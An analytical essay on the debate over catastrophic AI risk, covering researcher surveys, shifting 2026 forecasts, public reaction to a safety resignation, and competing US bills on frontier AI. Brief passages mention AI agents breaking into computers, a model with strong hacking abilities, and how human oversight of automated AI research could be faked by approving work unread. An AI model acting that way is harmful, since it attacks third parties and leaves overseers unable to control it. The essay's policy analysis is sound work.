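Only 21% of respondents knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard the term. The abstract says that 21% had "heard of" it, which understates their knowledge. People who knew the safety literature were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement.

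That may be true of some people, but the evidence for it is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The influence could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through the AI safety fellowship that funded the survey.

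People also readily agreed with general statements. In Field's survey, 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42% said AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. At least 19% must have agreed with both, so a headline quoting only one figure would mislead readers.

### The objection that the numbers are meaningless

Some researchers think nobody should ask for these probabilities. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, who read the 2023 questions and declined to answer. In some of the questions, respondents had to assume that someone would eventually build a machine better than people at every task. Dietterich said most respondents probably had not done a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the survey's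 questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell pointed out that AI Impacts had not invited authors from the main conferences on AI ethics.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers several of these complaints in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Only 15% of the people she contacted in 2023 took part, and the others might have been much less worried. But the invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Grace also found that respondents who had hardly ever thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction or a similar disaster, the same as everyone else.

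This check makes it very unlikely that a few committed risk researchers produced the result. It can't rule out that some people did not reply because they consider the subject silly, as Dietterich does. Grace knows of a few such cases and mentions a tiny informal poll in which they made up about a tenth of the people who did not reply.

Estimates can depend heavily on who is recruited, though. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average estimate before the discussion was 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The researchers in the 2023 survey averaged 16.2% on a very similar question. The Harvard audience chose to attend an event on AI risk, so its average can't be generalized to other groups.

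Grace's main defence is that even rough guesses are informative. Many people used to assume that nobody working in AI worried about extinction, and the surveys showed that some did. Governments also have to act on some guess about the future, whether or not they state it. Grace agrees that the forecasts are not very reliable and should lead to more careful study.

The survey answers are good evidence that worry is widespread among AI researchers, but poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. A respondent who writes 5% may mean only "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Someone used to estimating small probabilities might express the same feeling as 0.5%.

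Even professional forecasters can misreport such numbers. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its panel, it announced that experts gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. It had actually asked them what share of the panel would choose the "rapid" description in 2030. Similarly, predicting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote is different from giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning. After readers noticed the mistake, the institute corrected the wording in *Introducing LEAP*.

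### The forecasts of November 2026

In November 2026, several prominent forecasters moved their dates for advanced AI much earlier. In the AI Futures Project's update, every forecaster now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. Sentinel, a group that forecasts global risks, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported that month in *"I was seriously wrong"*. Earlier in the year, Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but by November he expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years.

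Others still expect a longer wait. Ege Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, and in the spring the institute's experts gave 2050 for AGI. The experts' forecast may already be outdated, since it came before the autumn's proofs and METR's assessment of Anthropic. In the same survey, the median expert expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks by 2030. In May, the best model already reached that rate on tasks of about three hours. If that task length doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's main measure has been doing, it would pass eight hours about five months later.

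The November forecasts are not independent of one another. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at one company, and other forecasters could read the same estimate. Forecasters also watch their colleagues. In the 2023 study, both groups said that learning that their peers had changed their views would be among the most informative things they could find out. Following peers is reasonable if they have found new evidence, but if everyone is reacting to everyone else, modest evidence can shift a whole community's forecasts.

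Forecasts now also depend more on politics. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who predicted AI's technical progress well have a much worse record on politics and culture, which will increasingly determine what happens. Nardo's example is Kokotajlo's earlier scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, which was mostly right about the technology but mostly wrong about politics. When a forecast holds "unless there is a deliberate slowdown", its usefulness depends on how well its author can judge whether a slowdown will happen.

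### GPT-5 and the proofs

A single AI release may reflect only its maker's choices about cost or timing, so David Sacks went further than the evidence justified when he treated GPT-5's disappointing launch in August 2025 as proof that the doomers were wrong. The institute's panel seems to have reacted more calmly. Nine months after its first survey, about three-quarters of the participants were within one point of their original answer on Silver's scale, and more of the rest had moved up than down.

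The proofs of 2026 deserved a bigger reaction. In 2025, the median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and the least optimistic quarter gave 30% or less. AI did so in September 2026. Anyone who had thought it unlikely even by 2040 should have concluded that they had misunderstood how fast AI was improving, at least in mathematics.

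How much the proofs should change forecasts about AI in other fields depends on how closely success in those fields is connected to success in mathematics. To use invented numbers, suppose someone gives a 10% chance that AI will soon match the best mathematicians, and thinks the proofs are ten times as likely if that is true as if it is false. The proofs should raise the estimate to about 53%. If the same person also gives a 10% chance that AI will soon match the best people in every profession, but thinks the proofs are only twice as likely if that is true, that estimate should rise to only about 18%. Raising both estimates by the same amount would ignore the fact that a computer can check a mathematical proof but not an argument in contract law.

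Patel says progress in mathematics is a major reason he changed his mind. That progress is stronger evidence about AI research, where results are also often quick to check, than about most other professions.

### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other fears

Researchers can test the distraction argument's claim about public opinion by checking whether people worry less about biased software or misinformation after reading about extinction.

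The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis later. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or praised its benefits, and then asked how worried they were about various risks.

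The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Whatever they had read, people were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which people have a fixed amount of worry, so worrying about extinction leaves less for present harms.

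The survey result does not refute every version of the distraction argument. A few headlines in a survey influence people much less than months of news coverage. More importantly, critics such as Bender and Hanna also complain about money and political attention, which are more limited than worry. A legislator who spends a hearing on superintelligence can't spend the same hours on hiring software. In September 2026 Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned that talk of new legal regimes should not distract from the laws that already apply to AI companies. Lind (2026) quotes her with approval in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*. To test this version, researchers would have to measure hearings, grants and prosecutions rather than opinions.

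None of the headlines said that AI was all hype, so the experiments also can't show whether capability critics make people complacent. Hearing that AI is all hype might reduce only people's fear of extinction, or it might reduce their concern about every harm from AI, including those the critics most want people to notice. Researchers could test this by adding a fourth kind of headline to the same experiment.

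Specialists may be harder to influence than the public. Field had each participant read one of four short texts, which ranged from Stuart Russell's explanation of the alignment problem to an ordinary news story that did not mention extinction. Concern about AI risk rose slightly afterwards, but too little to show that the texts had any effect.

### Reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 reached far more people than any earlier warning of its kind. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. When Jan Leike, who had led safety work at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, his post making a very similar complaint got 6.1 million views. A resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 got about a million in two days. Within roughly 48 hours of Coxon's post,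 the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell".

Coxon's argument was not new, so something else must explain the difference. Senior colleagues at Anthropic publicly supported him on a scale not seen before, and the public was already angry about AI for more ordinary reasons. In February and March 2026, polls had shown opinion on data centres shifting from an even three-way split to majority opposition. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 64% of people said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about higher electricity prices.

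Lichtenberg also offers a less flattering explanation, the availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right or wrong.

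Lichtenberg writes that "over 100 million accounts" were showing that extinction had become an acceptable subject, but that figure counts views, and one person can view a post several times. The views also aren't evidence that the audience believed the post, since many people share things in order to mock them.

In spring 2026, before Coxon's post, 42% of the American public on the institute's panel expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. But the public also thought a major AI disaster by 2050 was less likely, giving it a 35% chance compared with the experts' 62%. In the panel's first surveys, the public had expected slower progress than the experts on most questions.

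A pollster would have to ask the same question about extinction before and after the resignation to measure its effect on public opinion. The polls Lichtenberg cites are about data centres. Someone who opposes a data centre because of their electricity bill may welcome Coxon as an ally without believing that AI could kill everyone.

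## Where the two groups join and split over law

A family with a rising electricity bill, a union that expects layoffs and a researcher who fears extinction can all ask Congress to send inspectors into AI companies without agreeing about what AI can do. In the United States, such coalitions have formed mainly to protect state AI laws and to let outsiders check what the companies are doing. They tend to break up over rules that make sense only if AI will soon be much more capable.

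### State laws and federal pre-emption

Federal pre-emption means a law from Congress overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 House Republicans passed a measure to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress was also divided over pre-emption in children's online safety, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

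Both groups wanted states to keep their power to regulate AI, because Congress had passed so little legislation on it. People concerned about present harms relied on states for rules about hiring software, fake pornography and children's chatbots. Risk researchers relied on California, which passed SB 53. *Obsolete* calls it the first major American AI safety bill to pass.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its attention to catastrophic risk but opposed overriding state laws. In a story reposted by ArcaMax, he said states had already done far more on child safety and consumer protection than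 the draft would. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier (most advanced) AI, but thought overriding state laws would make it do more harm than good. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes a disagreement among Democrats about whether to compromise with Republicans or hold out for sweeping rules.

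Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for consumers' rights online, also objected to the pre-emption but offered to work with the sponsors. The sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, seven weeks after the draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. It would override state laws only on the catastrophic risks it covered, so states would keep their powers over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing. Public Knowledge then backed the bill. A release on Rep. Trahan's website says the sponsors rewrote it in response to the group's feedback. Sponsors have a reason to credit their supporters, but the release is unusually direct evidence that a campaign group changed an AI bill.

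The threat to state laws soon returned in the Senate. On September 14, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but also to override state laws. Two days later, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

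The signatories came from both sides of the usual division, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Sense Media as well as the Future of Life Institute, Kokotajlo and MIRI's Malo Bourgon. But the consumer groups joined largely on the risk researchers' terms. The letter they signed included a sentence about "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", and listed further rules on children's chatbots only among other measures that deserved attention. Neither DAIR nor any labour union signed.

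By December, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, and none would override stronger state laws. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call this a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. The letter may have helped, but the midterm elections may have too. Democrats take back Congress in January, so they have less reason to trade away state laws for Republican votes.

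### Safety plans, audits and whistleblowers

Three states have passed laws that both groups can use. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days and respect whistleblower protections. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of these companies, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

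Some of the people behind these laws later signed the September letter. Encode AI, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security Project Action sponsored SB 53. The first two work on AI safety, and the third campaigns on incomes and corporate power. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, signed too. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a wider consensus that developers should write and publish safety plans.

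People can support rules like these without agreeing on a forecast. A capability critic can use a published test to show that a company exaggerated, and a risk researcher can use the same test to show that a model is dangerous. An employee who is free to speak could also reveal either problem.

However, the laws cover much less of what worries the critics. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm done by Michigan's MIDAS software, which falsely accused people of fraud, would probably not have qualified. The penalties are also light. New York's law applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

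The federal government has started to move in the same direction. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

Audits and whistleblower protections are also among the six policy agreements in the joint essay in Asterisk.

| What the six writers agree on | What they want done |
|---|---|
| Nobody has solved alignment. | Fund research on it, and build other controls that work without it. |
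| Present AI should not control critical systems on its own. | Keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies and government decisions. |
| Outsiders need to see how companies make AI safe. | Require regular independent audits, protect whistleblowers, and give independent researchers legal protection. |
| Governments need their own experts. | Test models, follow the industry and coordinate defences. |
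| The spread of AI through the economy is generally good. | Help people adopt it, including for defence against cyberattacks. |
| Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous. | Get information about abilities, safeguards and incidents to the public quickly. |

The second agreement is a rule about how people use AI, so it applies however capable the system is. It would cover both an unreliable program that sets military targets and a highly capable one with its own goals. Kokotajlo's team adds that people might one day hand over important decisions to AI systems, after rigorous proof that the systems are aligned or under control.

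The fifth agreement shows how little the essay commits other capability critics to, since Bender wants people to be able to refuse AI.

All six want the public to know if AI starts improving rapidly, even though the two sides expect very different results from automated AI research.

A bill from August 2026 would partly do this by directing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to track how well AI can do AI research. CAISI could also ask companies that have testing agreements with it how much of this work gets no human review. The bill is close to what the joint essay recommends, but *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the office of Rep. George Whitesides, says the bill "responds directly" to a July statement by AI company employees.

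### California's veto and the limits on computing power

SB 1047, an earlier California bill, divided people who might have supported SB 53 together. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The state could have sued a developer whose failure to take reasonable care led to mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage.

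Hinton, Bengio and Marcus supported SB 1047. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and so did many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They feared that developers would be held responsible for what other people did with modified copies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models for their size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether they were used for critical decisions.

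Narayanan and Kapoor also thought the bill went too far. According to the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who reviewed their work for Jotwell, they consider laws against the dangers of superintelligence premature because nobody yet knows what those laws should target. Their argument does not apply to laws about present harms such as deepfakes, misinformation, lost jobs and damage to the environment. Ohm mostly agrees with them, but thinks they rely too much on resilience and say too little about the few investors who profit from AI and could block other safeguards.

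A limit on computing power has practical advantages. A company knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts, and the limit spares universities and small firms. To see what 10²⁶ calculations involves, suppose that a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. With 10,000 of these chips, training would take

*10²⁶ / (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds*

or about 290 days. With 100,000 chips it would take 29 days.

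A fixed computing limit becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today will need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. It will then be far below the limit, though just as dangerous. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) also uses 10²⁶. It counts later training as well as the original run, which would stop a company from avoiding the limit by splitting the work into stages, but not by using better methods.

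Critics of present harms think the law should not set its limit by computing power, because the formula that cut Idaho's disability assistance needed very little of it. They would rather regulate uses, such as decisions about benefits, hiring and policing, whatever software makes them.

Narayanan has suggested that closed-loop AI research, in which AI systems improve AI without people, is a better target for regulation than computing power. A rule aimed at it would fit his view of human oversight and address what risk researchers fear most, and it would still apply if better methods reduced the computing power needed for training. But it would be harder to enforce, because inspectors can count chips, while a company could appear to comply by having someone approve everything without reading it.

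The two groups disagree about open-weight models. Some risk researchers want limits on their release because a developer can't recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it, but Narayanan and Kapoor oppose such limits.

### Bernie Sanders and the superintelligence ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did people who agree on little else, such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser.

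Capability critics should have little reason to oppose a ban like this, since it would forbid something they think is impossible. It might even appeal to Newport, who objects to the race for superintelligence itself. But it also gives official support to the idea that superintelligence is coming, which many critics consider the most harmful part of the hype.

The conflict became public in spring 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a discussion called "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation". His guests included Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger. Bender and Hanna (2026) played clips of the event in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, joined by Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher. Hanna complained that Sanders mentioned data centres and labour only in passing before returning to the topic of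 extinction. She also mocked the phrase "pro-human", a slogan of the wider campaign against superintelligence.

Maréchal had recently attended another Sanders event, with unions representing nurses, teachers, flight attendants and car workers, and thought it was excellent, but she objected to his new allies. Sanders and the effective altruists both oppose the technology companies, she said, but that does not make them friends. She also pointed out that effective altruists were spending heavily on congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks.

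Maréchal also objected to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Nobody talks as though the bombs decide anything, so everyone can see that people are responsible for them. She and Hanna thought that warnings about AI with a will of its own let the people who build and deploy it avoid responsibility. That risk is real, but a law can avoid it by making the developer liable for whatever the system does.

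Bender argued that a treaty modeled on nuclear agreements would not fit, because governments would be making promises about private companies instead of their own weapons. This objection is weak because governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to restrict ozone-damaging chemicals made by private companies. Maréchal claimed an "overwhelming scientific consensus" against the fears Sanders described, but surveys of AI researchers do not show such a consensus.

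The criticism did not change Sanders's mind. In September he and other lawmakers introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). That is stricter than the 2025 statement, which would let the ban end. The bill would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. Critics who dislike the ban might still want the department, because it could investigate worker exploitation and faulty software even if nobody came close to superintelligence.

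### Calls from AI companies to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate pause.

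Rival companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law, which forbids many agreements to hold back products. That month, members of both parties introduced a bill to remove this obstacle. It would let companies coordinate to delay or limit high-risk models if their only purpose was to reduce security risks and they gave written notice first, according to the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026). Capability critics have reason to watch such an exemption closely, because companies might also use it to protect their profits.

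The calls grew louder in September, when the heads of several companies spoke of a pause and technology executives appealed to the United Nations. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that campaigns against AI in surveillance and war, responded on September 14 with *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). In it, the group's director, Evan Greer, said that people can't trust "these self-interested billionaires" but should believe them when they say the technology is dangerous. Greer wanted strict rules that hold companies responsible for harm already done and prevent more, without undermining open-source models or protecting the largest firms.

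Greer treats AI-enabled killing by people and attacks by swarms of AI agents as reasons for the same law, and so avoids choosing between believing the executives and dismissing them. Greer also asks lawmakers to listen to independent experts and the communities most affected instead of the companies.

A company's private lobbying is a better test of its sincerity than its public warnings. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, finds the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argues that it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Many AI safety advocates also criticised the bill. Here, people who share the company's stated fears suspected that its policies serve its business.

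The executives' warnings may also hurt their companies in court. On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced AI. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' statements that AI could threaten humanity (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, November 2026).

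The suit is an unusual test of the theory that such warnings are marketing. A company must either explain to a judge why it should be free to continue despite the danger it warned of, or admit that it exaggerated, which would embarrass it in front of its customers and investors. If it meant the warnings, it can answer that it is managing a real danger well.

California's own suit against OpenAI, filed four days later, relies less on speculation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026), the state argues that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. Someone who considers superintelligence a fairy tale could support this case, because the attack has already happened.

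### Three federal bills

The three federal proposals, none of which is law, share a basic design. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would arrange tests of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. Its July version required safety plans, independent audits and incident reports, with obligations that varied by the developer's size, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally backed the new version. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model.

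Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, to be the strongest of the three. Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy.

| Provision | Which bills have it | Whose concern it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by independent organisations | FRONTIER, MONITOR | Both groups |
| Tests by government staff inside the companies | SAFE AI | Both groups |
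| Power to block a dangerous model | All three | Mainly risk researchers |
| Approval before any advanced model is released | MONITOR | Risk researchers, and Marcus |
| Liability for unintended actions that affect third parties | SAFE AI | Both groups |
| Limits on how fast AI abilities grow | SAFE AI | Risk researchers |
| Human oversight of AI research | SAFE AI | Risk researchers, and Narayanan |
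| Stronger state laws stay in force | All three | Both groups |

Licensing divides people in unexpected ways. In 2023, Marcus asked the Senate for safety reviews before AI systems are released, and OpenAI also supported licences for powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose this approach because it favours companies that can afford the process. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law, so it may be less radical than it sounds.

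Liability has broader appeal. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, that company could recover its losses without proving that the agent was intelligent or that anyone intended the attack. Liability would also make developers pay for ordinary malfunctions. But it can't deter a catastrophe that causes human extinction, since nobody could sue afterward, or one whose damage far exceeds what the developer owns.

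The most novel provision would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow, or how much computing power and other resources go into them. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Narayanan could support this oversight power without accepting the forecast behind the limits on growth.

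Risk researchers will probably object most to the SAFE AI Act's timing. The Commerce Secretary could halt a model in an emergency almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would be 32 times as long by then.

Critics of present harms object instead that the main provisions of all three bills concern the most advanced models. These provisions would do little for a worker rejected by a simple hiring program or a town that doesn't want a data centre. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a broader approach. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes six principles that cover both catastrophic risks and other harms. Putting both in one law could attract more supporters, but it would also give opponents more to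 object to.

### Whether predictions changed policy

Politicians often mention warnings about AI, but it is harder to show that the warnings changed what they did. The best evidence is a politician's own account. Whitesides's office named the employees' statement as the reason for his bill. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) cited "AI experts and industry executives" in September and called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Beyer on both recent AI incidents and experts' warnings. These statements show that warnings influenced how the sponsors justified their bills, and probably why they wrote them, but not how much of that influence came from the warnings rather than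 the incidents.

Marcus thinks that predictions of imminent AGI have made policy worse. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that people who wanted to slow AI down gave AI companies free publicity and made them rich by saying that AI would soon change everything. He says these predictions also convinced the White House that language models were vital to national survival, so governments wanted the technology for themselves and began using unreliable systems in war.

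Marcus's main example is the quarrel between Anthropic and Pete Hegseth, who runs the US military. By his account, Amodei refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or for drones without a person in control. Hegseth rejected these limits, and OpenAI signed a contract with weaker ones. Marcus suggests Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part because of the hype".

Some direct evidence supports the part about the companies. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman knew firsthand why he had started OpenAI, though he may also have enjoyed teasing a critic.

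Marcus's claim about governments is plausible, but he cites no statement from Hegseth or anyone else to support it. The US military began the Maven programme in 2017, long before most politicians had heard of AGI. It might have wanted language models simply because they sort intelligence reports quickly. AI companies made large claims of their own, and rivalry with China would have given governments a motive even if risk researchers had kept quiet.

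Marcus says society should work much harder on AI safety even if AGI is 10 or 20 years away, and he fears that false alarms will leave people unprepared for a real one. His essay also relies on the view that the promised abilities had not arrived, but the proofs from later in 2026 made that view harder to defend, at least for mathematics.

Claims that AI has stalled can also serve political ends. After GPT-5's disappointing launch, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong". According to *Obsolete*, people who thought regulation was holding AI back saw an opportunity that AI ethics researchers, who also doubted AGI but wanted regulation, did not get. Kokotajlo called the comments by Krishnan and Sacks "deranged and/or dishonest".

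This shows that people used the argument, but not that it changed the law. Republicans had tried to block state AI laws before GPT-5 came out, so the disappointing launch gave them a new reason for something they already wanted. The episode still matters to capability critics because Marcus and Krishnan could both cite the same weak product, Marcus to demand rules for unreliable machines and Krishnan to argue that the warnings had been wrong.

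Bullock describes a change in the opposite direction. For months, Trump administration officials had dismissed concerns about AI and national security. Their statements and actions changed noticeably after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. The timing suggests that a demonstration persuaded officials after predictions had failed to, but other pressures were also growing. Interviews with those officials, or their internal records, could show how much Mythos mattered.
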